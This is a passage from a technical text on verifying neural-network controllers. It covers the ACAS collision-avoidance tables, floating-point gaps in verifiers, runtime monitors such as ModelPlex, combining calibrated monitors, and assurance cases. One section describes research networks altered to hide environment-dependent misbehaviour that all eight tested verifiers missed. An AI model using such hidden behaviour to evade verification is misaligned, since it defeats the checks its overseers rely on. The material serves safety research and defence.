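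| More signals | The software computes what the verifier analysed | A different chip adds numbers in a different order | Comparison with the verified setup |
| No runtime signal | The certified property is the one the user needs | A correct copy of a table reproduces bad advice | Analysis of the requirement before use |
| No runtime signal | Labels keep their meaning | "Urgent" comes to mean 24 hours instead of 4 | Review whenever a definition changes |
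| No runtime signal | The model serves its original purpose | A tool for ordering a queue decides who goes home | Approval of each new use |

In the collision-avoidance prototypes of Christensen and colleagues, the networks for horizontal advisories receive distance, angle and heading, but not speed. The design assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, although the aviation standards cover speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,010 feet per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on from 10,000 feet apart will meet in 25 seconds if both fly at 200 feet per second, but in 10 seconds if one flies at 800. The three inputs are the same in both cases, but a gate that also received the speeds could refuse the faster encounter.

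The same design assumes that every other aircraft broadcasts its position. An aircraft with a broken transmitter produces no input, so the gate has nothing to reject.

### When the certified property is the wrong one

A certificate establishes one property, *P*, but the user needs another, *Q*, and has to assume that *P* implies *Q*. For the aircraft networks, *P* is agreement with a table of advisories and *Q* is that the aircraft don't collide. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the ground truth, so a network that matches it perfectly also reproduces its mistakes.

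In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) looked for such mistakes in a table from the same family. They analysed run 13 of ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, which tells pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The ACAS Xu networks compress different tables, so the error rates below don't apply to them. But developers produced both kinds of table in a similar way, by optimising a probabilistic model of how aircraft move.

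A near mid-air collision, in the definition the group used, means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The analysis had three steps:

1. For each advisory, work out a safe region, meaning the relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near mid-air collision.
2. Prove with a theorem prover, KeYmaera, that these regions are correct for a model in which the aircraft fly straight when viewed from above.
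3. At every grid point of the table, check whether the table's advisory is safe according to its region.

The third step covered 648.6 billion points. With a pilot who reacts after 3 seconds, 97.7 percent of them were either safe or points where no advisory could help. At the other 2.3 percent (about 15.2 billion points), the table's choice could lead to a near mid-air collision even though a better advisory was available.

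The 97.7 percent combines provably safe points with hopeless ones. An earlier paper on run 12, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, counts them separately for 4,461,600 head-on states and a pilot who reacts at once. In that sample, 99.0 percent of the advisories were provably safe. Of the 44,306 that were not, a different advisory would have resolved 32,782, and the other 11,524 were hopeless. (The paper gives the unsafe share as 1.2 percent, but its own counts come to 1.0 percent.)

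In one of the run 13 cases, the other aircraft is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 feet per second. The pilot is climbing at 50 feet per second and the other aircraft is descending at the same rate. If nobody intervenes, they reach the same altitude at 12 seconds, while still far apart horizontally, and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they pass at 22 seconds. But the table advises the pilot not to climb. The pilot levels off after gaining about 155 feet, the other aircraft descends 1,111 feet, and they pass with 66 feet between them. The group traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers were then improving.

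The 2.3 percent figure is a poor estimate of danger in flight for several reasons. In the model, the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely, whereas the real system often corrects itself a few seconds later. The model also omits the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for the ground and for coordination with other aircraft. The grid is finer where encounters are more dangerous, so 2.3 percent of grid points does not correspond to 2.3 percent of encounters. Finally, the analysis predates the 2018 industry standard for ACAS Xa by three years.

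The case still shows what can happen when developers certify that a network agrees with a table. If they built a safety net on this table, they would count a network as wrong at this point if it let the pilot keep climbing, and they would store "do not climb" in the fallback to override it.

Once someone finds an error like this, it no longer belongs in the last group of the table. A runtime check can use the safe regions because they depend on quantities the system already measures. Jeannin and colleagues suggest comparing the lookup table's final advisory with its safe region and replacing the advisory if necessary. They also suggest building the regions into the optimisation that produces the lookup table, or into the in-flight adjustments.

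Agreement with the table can also mean different things between grid points. ACAS Xa interpolates between them, and Jeannin and colleagues show that interpolation can select an advisory that isn't best at any corner of the surrounding grid cell. The box test for the ACAS Xu networks permits only advisories from the corners, so a network could pass it and still differ from an interpolated table.

### Safe single steps and unsafe flights

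We may also learn little about a whole flight from a property of one decision. Researchers have proved many such properties of the ACAS Xu networks, for example that the system orders a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the networks prevent collisions over a complete encounter. They made the task easy by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

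The method starts from every possible near mid-air collision and works backwards one second at a time, looking for a path from a starting state outside the system's range. It rounds positions, speeds and headings before running the network to keep the number of cases finite. It usually found an unsafe path within a minute, and replaying the path without rounding also ended in a near mid-air collision. In one case, the other aircraft approaches from behind and the drone is already moving out of the way, but the system turns the drone back into the other aircraft's path.

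Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near mid-air collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude. When the altitude difference was changing, they found an average of 0.07, or about one in every 14 batches.

Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. A gate could enforce that range, but it would refuse almost every real drone flight, because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres an hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises. Bak and Tran analysed the networks and not the original table, so their result doesn't show how many of these failures come from the table and how many from compressing it.

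### Reused models, new definitions and wrong units

A property that is adequate for one decision can be useless for another. Suppose 1 percent of patients are ill, and a certificate guarantees that a model misclassifies at most 2 percent of scans. A model that calls every scan healthy is wrong only 1 percent of the time, so it satisfies the certificate. If a hospital uses the model to decide which scans a specialist reads first, a mistake only causes a delay, because the specialist eventually reads every scan. If the hospital later uses it to decide who can go home without seeing a specialist, it could send home every ill patient. A gate on scans accepts them in both cases because the scans are the same.

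Labels can change meaning while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a clinic trains a model to sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine", using messages that staff labelled urgent if they needed a reply within 4 hours. The clinic later stops reading routine messages every day and redefines "urgent" as needing a reply within 24 hours. The model still labels a message that needs a reply within 12 hours as routine. Checking a labelled sample will catch this error only if the checkers use the new definition.

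Units are easier to handle, but a range check catches only some unit errors. According to Bak and Tran, the ACAS Xu networks expect distances from 0 to 60,760 feet. The upper limit equals 18,520 metres, so any distance within the range still passes the check if a sensor reports it in metres. An aircraft 3,000 metres away is entered as 3,000 feet, and the network responds as if it were less than a third as far away.

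The range for the drone's own speed, 100 to 1,200 feet per second, gives a little more protection. If a sensor reports metres per second instead, the gate rejects a reading of 50 but accepts one of 150. The gate catches unit errors in angles more reliably. The networks expect radians, from −π to π, so if a sensor reports degrees, the gate rejects every direction except those within about 3 degrees of straight ahead.

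Comparing successive inputs reveals some of the remaining errors. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at a combined 100 metres (328 feet) per second. If only the distance is in metres, it falls by 100 each second while the reported speeds add up to 328, and a monitor can detect the contradiction. If the speeds are also in metres per second, they add up to 100 and the inputs are consistent, so the monitor needs a unit label or a separate source of distance to detect the error.

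### When the computer gets a different answer

Even if *P* is the right property, most verifiers analyse a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed program rounds after nearly every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates the difference with short sums. In single precision, the numbers just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ changes nothing. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

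The order of the terms also matters. In double precision, a computer that works from left to right gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. A neural network adds up thousands of products in an order that can depend on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

Szász and colleagues therefore call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds are correct for the network computed with exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they are correct for everything the deployed program can output, under any order of operations its computer might use.

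A verifier that is sound in theory may not be sound in practice. Many verifiers enclose each intermediate result in an interval and round the ends outwards, so that the exact answer always stays inside. For 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ in double precision, working from left to right, every step is exact, and the interval contains only the correct sum, 2. But a computer that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the 1s one at a time loses each to rounding and ends with 0, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that interval methods can fail in this way whenever the computer may use any order. The methods are safe if the verifier follows the same order and precision as the computer. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to find the worst one, a problem the group suspects is NP-hard.

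To test real verifiers, they altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that it has hidden behaviour that depends on the computer. In some computing environments it classifies 98.11 percent of test images correctly, and in others only 0.11 percent. The images themselves are ordinary, so an input gate has nothing unusual to detect. One test used networks that react to precision and three used networks that react to the order of operations, with increasing difficulty. The group ran eight verifiers on 100 images:

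| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easy | Order, medium | Order, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |

All eight verifiers missed the hidden behaviour in the precision test and in the hardest order test. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes in the medium test to luck, since no theorem guarantees them. However, none of the eight computing environments they tried triggered the hidden behaviour in the hardest network, so the verifiers missed behaviour that was possible but never observed.

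DeepPoly's results for the ACAS Xu boxes are probably still right, because nobody designed those networks to exploit rounding.

### False certificates for ordinary networks

Rounding can also invalidate certificates for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two ordinary image classifiers and verified them with MIPVerify. They darkened each test image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched within the certified distance for an image with a different label. They took 32 images from each of two data sets and tested each image on five implementations of the same network, for a total of 320 cases. They found a counterexample to the verifier's claim in 82 cases, 32 of which came from the fastest and least precise implementation.

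These images were at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of all certificates are false. Jia and Rinard still warn against compensating by claiming a slightly smaller radius than the verifier reports, because nobody has proved how large the error can be.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of the practical risk. Murray tested the formally verified Lipschitz certifier from 2025, which uses exact arithmetic and assumes that the network does too. For three normally trained networks, he searched around every certified test image at the usual radius and found no counterexample. He found false certificates only for specially constructed images, at radii of about two millionths or less. He then altered the weights to make rounding errors far larger, while test accuracy fell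 by less than two percentage points. The certifier still certified most of the previously certified digit images. Depending on the data set, 0.25 to 7.9 percent of the certificates were demonstrably false.

Murray's own certifier adds rounding to the test. It certifies an input at radius *r* only if, for every rival label,

> measured margin > *Lr* + *E*₀ + *Eᵣ*

Here *L* is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin, *E*₀ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the input, and *Eᵣ* bounds that error everywhere within *r* of it. The bounds hold for any order of addition, so they deal with the problem Szász and colleagues raised, as long as the computer follows the standard rounding rules. For the altered networks, the new certifier rejects every input.

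For handwritten digits, this extra safety only slightly reduces the share of test images that are both certified and correctly classified, from 95.40 to 95.17 percent. For CIFAR-10, the share falls from 35.95 to 16.96 percent, although using measurements made before deployment raises it to 27.52 percent. The certifier certifies nothing at half precision. The proof also doesn't cover hardware that merges several operations into one or uses its own rounding rules.

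Engineers can at least record which arithmetic a proof is about. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for describing neural networks in the proof language Lean, makes the user choose between an executable, bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic and a simpler rounding model for proofs. It treats the computer's built-in arithmetic as fast but unproved and lists it among the things the user has to trust.

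### Declaring units, versions and purposes

The natural reply to the argument at the start of this section is to let the gate observe more. A sensor can attach a unit and a status to each reading, and the program that calls the model can send its software version and its purpose. The gate then observes the pair (*o(s)*, *d(s)*), where *d(s)* is the declaration. It can reject "3,000 m" and accept "3,000 ft", or accept a scan when it will be used to order the queue and reject the same scan when it will be used to decide which patients go home.

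This works as long as the declarations are true. If a sensor sends metres with the label "ft", the gate receives the same input as it would from a correct sensor, and the same proof applies to these two cases. Labelling replaces the assumption that distances are in feet with the assumption that the labels are correct.

The new assumption is an improvement only if the label and the reading are rarely wrong together. Suppose one installation in 1,000 sends the wrong unit. If the sensor generates the label itself and gets it wrong in 1 percent of those cases, the gate misses one faulty installation for every 100,000 installations. But if the installer believes that the sensor uses feet and types "ft" into a settings file, the label is wrong in every faulty installation and the gate catches none of them.

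A sensor's status has a similar weakness. A self-test detects only the faults its designers thought of, so a speed sensor stuck at 20 may still report "OK". A second sensor that works on a different principle provides stronger evidence.

Instead of relying on a software version number, a gate can compute a hash of the model's files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight. But a hash doesn't identify the arithmetic the computer performs. In tests by Szász and colleagues, one altered network got 0.11 percent of images right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed ten at a time, with the same files, library and graphics processor. A declaration of all three would have been true in both cases, so it would not have distinguished them.

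The operator can add the number of inputs per batch to the declaration, but other details may matter too. Szász and colleagues expect that practical soundness will require strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier also follows. The operator can also run stored inputs at startup and compare the outputs, bit for bit, with those from the verified setup. This would expose a change of precision in most networks but could miss a difference that affects only inputs outside the stored set.

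A declaration can't help an input gate detect a faulty requirement, because developers who believe that their table is right will declare that it is. The bad advisories in ACAS Xa became detectable only when someone compared the table with an independent model of flight.

Purpose is the hardest assumption to verify, because it depends on what people do with the answer. People who need an answer also have a reason to declare whichever purpose the gate accepts. The hospital could give its queueing software an access key and have the gate refuse requests from any other program. This prevents accidental reuse, but a doctor can still look at the queue and send home the patients at the bottom. The hospital can find such cases later by searching its records for patients who went home before a specialist had read their scans.

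## Monitoring dynamics, sensors and outputs

An input gate decides before the model acts. Other runtime monitors wait for more evidence, such as the model's answer or the vehicle's next movement, so they can test assumptions that a check on one input cannot:

| What the monitor observes | When it can act | Assumption it can test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Before the model runs | The input lies in the verified region | Box lookup |
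| Internal activations | Before anyone uses the answer | The network processes this input much as it did its training inputs | Activation boxes |
| Output | Before the command takes effect | The safety proof allows this command | Check on a proposed speed |
| History | After several steps | Readings agree with one another over time | Drift check |
| Physical state | After the vehicle has moved | The vehicle moves as the model predicts | Comparison of predicted and measured position |

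A monitor that waits for more evidence leaves the fallback less time to act. Software can discard a bad command before it reaches the brakes, but it can compare predicted and measured movement only after the car has moved.

### From a safety proof to a runtime check

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method for deriving monitors from a proof about a physical system. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* illustrates it with the simple car from the first section, which must stay at a positive position *p*. At least every *T* seconds, the controller chooses a velocity *v*. The method has five steps:

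1. Model the system as a loop. The controller may choose any *v* for which *p* + *Tv* > 0, and the car then moves at *v* for at most *T* seconds.
2. Prove that *p* stays positive however often the loop runs.
3. Write *p*⁺, *v*⁺ and *t*⁺ for the values after the controller has acted, where *t* is a clock. Ask whether the model's controller could have produced them from the old values.
4. Use a theorem prover to turn this question into plain arithmetic.
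5. At each control step, insert the actual numbers and evaluate the formula.

For this car, the result is

> *p*⁺ = *p* and *p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0 and *t*⁺ = 0.

The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a safe velocity and reset the clock. Step 1 permits a range of behaviour, so one proof covers every controller that stays within that range, including a neural network nobody has analysed.

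Suppose the car is at 10 metres and *T* is 0.5 seconds. If the network proposes −15 metres per second, the car would be at 2.5 metres after half a second, so the command passes. If it proposes −25 metres per second, the car would be at −2.5 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and the fallback sets the velocity to zero. A range check on the input would accept the 10-metre position in both cases.

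Monitoring the requirement *p* > 0 directly would be too late, because it fails only once the car has crossed the line.

### Checking commands, predictions and movement

The formula above is a controller monitor. It assumes that the car travels at exactly the commanded velocity. Real cars do not, so ModelPlex has two other monitors.

A prediction monitor allows for a limited difference between the commanded and actual velocity. If they can differ by up to 4 metres per second, the monitor requires *p* + *T*(*v*⁺ − 4) > 0. From 10 metres, a command of −15 passes because the car could get no lower than 0.5 metres. A command of −17 satisfies the original formula but fails this one, because the car could reach −0.5 metres.

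A model monitor compares the car's movement with the model afterwards. Half a second after a command of −15, the car should be between 0.5 and 4.5 metres. If it is at 0.2 metres, it is still safe, but it has moved faster than the model allows. The proof no longer covers what the car will do next, so the fallback has to take over.

These monitors resemble the Simplex design, which also switches to a safe controller. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors differ in that they come from the verified model, have their own correctness proof, and check the physics as well as the control decisions.

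The neural cruise controller in the first section was safe under linear vehicle dynamics but unsafe under nonlinear ones, and a model monitor could have exposed this problem. A model monitor can also catch the false speed reading from the braking example if the distance sensor works. A car travelling at 34 metres per second while its sensor reports 20 gets 1.7 metres closer to the obstacle in a twentieth of a second, instead of 1 metre. If each distance reading may be off by half a metre, the monitor may not detect the difference over such a short interval. Over one second, the car gets 34 metres closer instead of 20, which errors of that size cannot explain. The monitor can't determine whether the speed sensor, the distance sensor or the model is wrong, but the certificate doesn't apply in any of these cases.

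*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) examines when a fallback can still help. If the monitor rejects a command before it takes effect, replacing the command keeps the system safe. If the physical system departs from the model, the proof covers a fallback that intervenes at the start of the departure, but a real monitor detects the departure one measurement later. The engineer therefore needs a safety margin for that interval. No margin is large enough if there is no limit on how far the real system can differ from the model.

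### Slow drift in a sensor

Real sensors are inexact, so a monitor has to check whether any true values within the sensors' error could explain the readings. The 2018 paper shows that the result depends on how far back in time the monitor checks. In its example, an aircraft measures another aircraft's speed, which is constant in the model. Each reading may be off by up to 0.1, so two readings within that error can differ by up to 0.2.

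With a sensor error of 0.1, a monitor that compares only consecutive readings accepts any change of up to 0.2, even if the speed rises slightly at every step. After *n* steps, the total unnoticed deviation can reach 2Δ(*n* + 1), where Δ is the sensor error. After nine steps, that is 2.0, four times the speed of 0.5 in the paper's example.

The remedy is to keep a running range of true values that would explain all readings so far. Suppose the readings are 0.45, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.70:

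| Reading | True speeds that explain it | True speeds that explain all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | none |

No two consecutive readings differ by more than 0.1, so the simpler monitor accepts them all. The running range is empty after the fourth reading, which proves that the speed changed or the sensor exceeded its stated error. The range monitor stores only the two ends of the range. For a quantity that should change, such as a position, it first shifts the range by the movement the model predicts.

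The guarantee assumes that the sensor error never exceeds Δ, but a broken sensor that always reports 0.5 would always pass this monitor. The controller must also choose commands that are safe for every true value consistent with the readings, not just the most likely one.

### Verifying the network against the same formula

An engineer can also use the monitor's formula to check the network before deployment. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use a verifier to search for a state that the safety proof covers but in which the network's command violates the formula. If no such state exists, the network keeps the system safe without a monitor. This result holds for trips of any length because each permitted command leads to another covered state. Tools that analyse the network and the physics together often cover only seconds.

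The KeYmaera X paper tried both uses on a simulated car that follows another car in a single lane. Let *x* and *v* be the position and speed of the network's car, and *y* and *w* those of the car in front. The network's car can count on a deceleration of at least *b*, the front car may brake at up to *B*, and *L* is the length of a car. The proof covers states in which

> *x* + *v*²/(2*b*) + *L* < *y* + *w*²/(2*B*),

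which means that if both cars brake now, they stop without touching. Suppose both travel at 30 metres per second, with *b* = 5, *B* = 8 and *L* = 5. The difference between their positions must then exceed 38.75 metres. If the network wants to hold its speed and decides once a second, the car covers another 30 metres before it can brake, so the formula requires 68.75 metres. At 50 metres, the network may brake but may not hold its speed.

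In 3.6 hours, the verifier listed nearly 15,000 regions in which the network's command violated the formula. The network also crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulations in which the front car braked hard, although every simulation started from a state in which a crash was avoidable. It never crashed when a monitor replaced its unsafe commands, or when a shield chose its most probable permitted action.

The front car had rarely braked hard during training, so the group trained a smaller network with frequent emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. Verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking front car. An engineer who can't eliminate the unsafe regions through training could use the list of regions as an input gate, with braking as the fallback.

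Some results pointed to faults in the simulator. In 40 of the starting situations, the car crashed even if it braked immediately, which the proof rules out. The simulator computed movement in steps that were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. In the simulator's original configuration, "brake" lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 accelerated to 15. An output monitor designed on the assumption that "brake" slows the car would approve this command, and only a monitor of the car's movement could detect the mistake.

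The shield was meant to be active only while the environment behaved as modelled, but the simulator differed from the model so much that a full check would have switched the shield off in most states. The group therefore checked only whether the proof covered the current state. The absence of crashes is good evidence that the monitor works, but the theorem does not guarantee that crashes cannot happen in this simulator.

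### What a perception network has to get right

These monitors need a measured position, but many systems use a neural network to estimate position from a camera image. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues derive a condition on the network's outputs without analysing the network or its images.

Their example is an aircraft that taxis along a centre line. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, and a controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. In the simplest version, position and heading each have three values (left, centre or right). The derivation works as follows:

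1. Model the controller and the aircraft's movement as a machine with finitely many states, and let the network's estimates be anything at all.
2. Add an error state for leaving the taxiway or turning too far.
3. Find every sequence of estimates that can lead to the error state. Since the true position is unknown in use, a sequence counts as unsafe if any possible true position would lead to an error.
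4. Remove the unsafe sequences. The sequences that remain are the condition.

This is the weakest condition that guarantees safety from estimates alone, so it allows harmless mistakes. For example, if the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight ahead, the network may report that it is to the left and pointing right, because the controller steers straight ahead in either case.

Suppose the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is left of the line and pointing straight ahead. The controller steers right, and the aircraft ends up right of the line, pointing right. If the network repeats the estimate, the aircraft turns too far. The monitor therefore accepts the estimate the first time but rejects it the second, which a check on single estimates could not do because the two estimates are identical.

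The monitor has 7 states, one for each combination of position and heading that the model aircraft can reach, compared with 99 for the model of controller and aircraft. With 303 possible estimates instead of 9, the monitor has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to generate. In effect, it calculates the aircraft's position from the commands it has received. It therefore needs no second sensor, but a gust of wind or a slippery surface can make it wrong.

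Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated how often the monitor would intervene by measuring the network's mistakes on 11,108 images. The probability of at least one intervention approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The system therefore needs a fallback it can use regularly.

### Combining uncertain monitors

A monitor cannot check some assumptions with certainty at runtime. For example, it may only be able to estimate the probability that the hill ahead is as gentle as the proof assumed. Ruchkin and colleagues use three steps to combine such estimates into a single measure of confidence that the certificate applies.

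To verify a system under explicit assumptions, the engineer first verifies boxes of starting states and model parameters, as for an exact gate. The boxes that pass form an assumption sufficient for safety. The engineer then splits this assumption into parts that separate monitors can check, such as "the system started in a verified state" and "the system moves as modelled".

**Each assumption gets its own calibrated monitor.** A monitor is calibrated if its outputs match how often its assumption holds, so that the assumption holds in 90 percent of the cases where the monitor outputs 0.9. Raw outputs are rarely that accurate, so the engineer adjusts them using recorded runs. The group uses Platt scaling, which rescales and shifts the logarithm of the odds. For example, halving the logarithm turns 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) into 0.75 (3 to 1).

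If safety requires both assumptions and they are independent, the confidence that both hold is the product of the monitors' outputs. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.72. Averaging the outputs would give 0.85, which is impossible because the probability that both assumptions hold can't exceed 0.8, the probability of the less likely one.

### When assumptions fail together

The product is right only if the assumptions are independent. Without that condition, the probability that both hold can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80:

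| How the violations are related | Both hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| They are independent | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| They coincide as often as possible | 0.80 | 0.90 |

When two assumptions must both hold, treating them as independent is usually conservative if their violations share a cause, although Ruchkin and colleagues write that independence is conservative except in that case. If fog violates both assumptions at once, the probability that both hold is higher than the product of their separate probabilities, so 0.72 is too low. The product is too high when a cause violates one assumption but protects the other, as when rain makes the road slippery but washes dust off the camera.

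A shared cause of failure is much more dangerous for backups. If a system needs only one of two sensors, the chance that both fail is 2 percent when they fail independently, but it can be 10 percent when a common cause makes them fail together. The two Ariane 5 units that shut down together are an extreme case.

An engineer who doesn't know how the violations are related can subtract the sum of the failure probabilities from 1 instead of multiplying the confidences. For confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 1 − (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.70, a lower bound that holds however the violations are related, as long as the individual probabilities are right. With ten assumptions at 0.99 each, the result is 0.90, almost the same as the product. With ten at 0.9 each, it is 0, so the method is useful only when each assumption is very likely to hold. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest a more precise approach using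 copulas, functions that describe how random quantities depend on one another.

### Calibration and conservatism

Two kinds of error matter for the combined confidence. The expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency. The conservatism error is the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeds the actual frequency. If it is zero or negative, the monitor is conservative.

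Ruchkin and colleagues prove a bound for each, measured against actual safety. The calibration error is at most *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃, where

- *e*₁ limits how often the real system is safe when it behaves in a way the model cannot,
- *e*₂ limits how often the modelled system is safe when the assumptions are violated, and
- *e*₃ is the monitor's calibration error with respect to the assumptions.

If the combined monitor overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most *e*, it also overestimates the probability of safety by at most *e*. This bound on conservatism does not require *e*₁ or *e*₂. The bound follows because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, and the system may still be safe when they fail, so the true probability of safety is at least as high as that of the assumptions.

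Suppose the assumptions hold with probability 0.72, and the system remains safe in 18 percent of violations. The true probability of safety is then 0.77, close to the stated 0.72. If the system remained safe in 90 percent of violations, the true probability would be 0.97. The stated 0.72 would still be conservative, but poorly calibrated, and it would trigger the fallback far too often.

The calibration and conservatism bounds both start from the error of the combined monitor, which the engineer must bound separately. For the product, both require that the assumptions are independent once the product is known, and that each monitor's output contains everything the product reveals about its assumption. Only the calibration bound also needs a condition on how much the outputs vary.

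The bound on the product's conservatism is weak. When the product is 0.72, each output must be at least 0.72, so even with perfectly calibrated monitors, the theorem guarantees only a probability of 0.72², or 0.52, that both assumptions hold. The group therefore proposed squaring the product, which makes it more cautious but somewhat less well calibrated.

### A car on a hill and a vehicle under water

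The group tested the method on two simulated systems with neural controllers. In the first, an underpowered car must build enough speed to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. The verified model uses the gentler of two possible hills. One monitor estimates whether the starting position and sensor errors were in the verified set, and the other tests whether the last six observations fit the model. The position and speed readings alone don't reveal the slope, so an input gate would miss a steeper hill.

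In the second system, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. In a third of the runs, a fin gets stuck and limits how fast the vehicle can turn. One monitor estimates whether the vehicle's position and heading are in the verified set, and the other tests whether the vehicle moves as modelled.

The table compares the monitors' outputs with what actually happened:

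| Monitor | Car: calibration error | Car: conservatism error | Underwater vehicle: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: conservatism error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Dynamics monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Squared product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
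| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

For the car, the product's calibration error is roughly half that of either monitor alone. For the underwater vehicle, its error is only 0.004 lower than the state monitor's, a difference much smaller than the variation between repeated tests. The product reduces overconfidence in both systems. It also ranks safe situations above unsafe ones more often than either monitor alone, doing so in 78 percent of pairs for the car and 82 percent for the underwater vehicle.

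Logistic regression, which learns from data how to combine the outputs, does at least as well as the product on all four measures. But it needs recordings in which both monitors ran together, while the product lets teams develop and calibrate their monitors independently.

The product can still be seriously overconfident. With a conservatism error of 0.18, an output of 0.95 could mean a 77 percent chance of safety. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to correct this by penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, the product became conservative, with an error of −0.08, but its calibration error nearly tripled to 0.31. For the car, the conservatism error barely moved, from 0.180 to 0.176, because the dynamics monitor became more overconfident when its output was above 0.9. They suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than as the final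 decision on whether the system is safe.

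## Putting the gate into an assurance argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a gated system, it connects the certificate, the gate and the monitors, each of which supports part of the decision about whether the system is safe enough to put into use. Hodge and colleagues describe assurance cases as the most widely used way to show that a system meets its safety requirements. They add that someone has to approve the case before deployment and maintain it for as long as the system operates.

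### The parts of an assurance case

Damour and colleagues wrote an assurance case for their ACAS Xu hybrid, in which a gate switches from small networks to the original table of advisories wherever a network might disagree with it. They used a notation from RESSAC, a European aviation project. The table lists the usual parts of such an argument, with examples that fit the hybrid:

| Element | Role | Example |
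|---|---|---|
| Claim | Statement the developer has to support | The developers have found and dealt with every situation the networks can't handle |
| Reasoning | Link from the evidence to the claim | Every box either passed verification or uses the table |
| Backing | Grounds for trusting the reasoning | A proof that the verifier never passes a bad box |
| Evidence | Documented result | Verification results for 304,000 boxes |
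| Context | Limits on where the argument applies | Horizontal avoidance only |
| Assumption | Statement taken as given | The two aircraft fly at 438 and 414 feet per second |
| Defeater | Reason the conclusion may be false | Agreement with the standard table may not be enough |

The complete case has 120 elements and addresses the objectives of ARP4754A, the aviation industry's guidance for developing aircraft systems.

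An assurance case should include defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its claims, as well as reasons to approve the system. Damour and colleagues record a defeater against the claim that networks need no further validation if they provably match the ACAS Xu table, which aviation authorities have accepted as part of a standard. The defeater is that nobody can trace a network's behaviour back to individual requirements. In response, they ran simulated encounters to compare the hybrid's behaviour in flight with that of the original table.

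These simulations are useful because a network can pass the box test and still differ from the table at a corner, which could change the flight path. But they can't expose an error in the table itself. To address the defeater, a developer also needs to compare the table with an independent model of flight, as Jeannin and colleagues did for a related table.

### Turning an assumption into a claim

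An assumption needs a justification but no test results. Once a monitor checks it, it becomes a claim that the model acts only while the condition holds. The developer then has to show four things:

1. The monitor checks the condition that the certificate needs.
2. It detects violations often enough.
3. It reacts before a violation causes harm.
4. The fallback is safe in the situations it receives.

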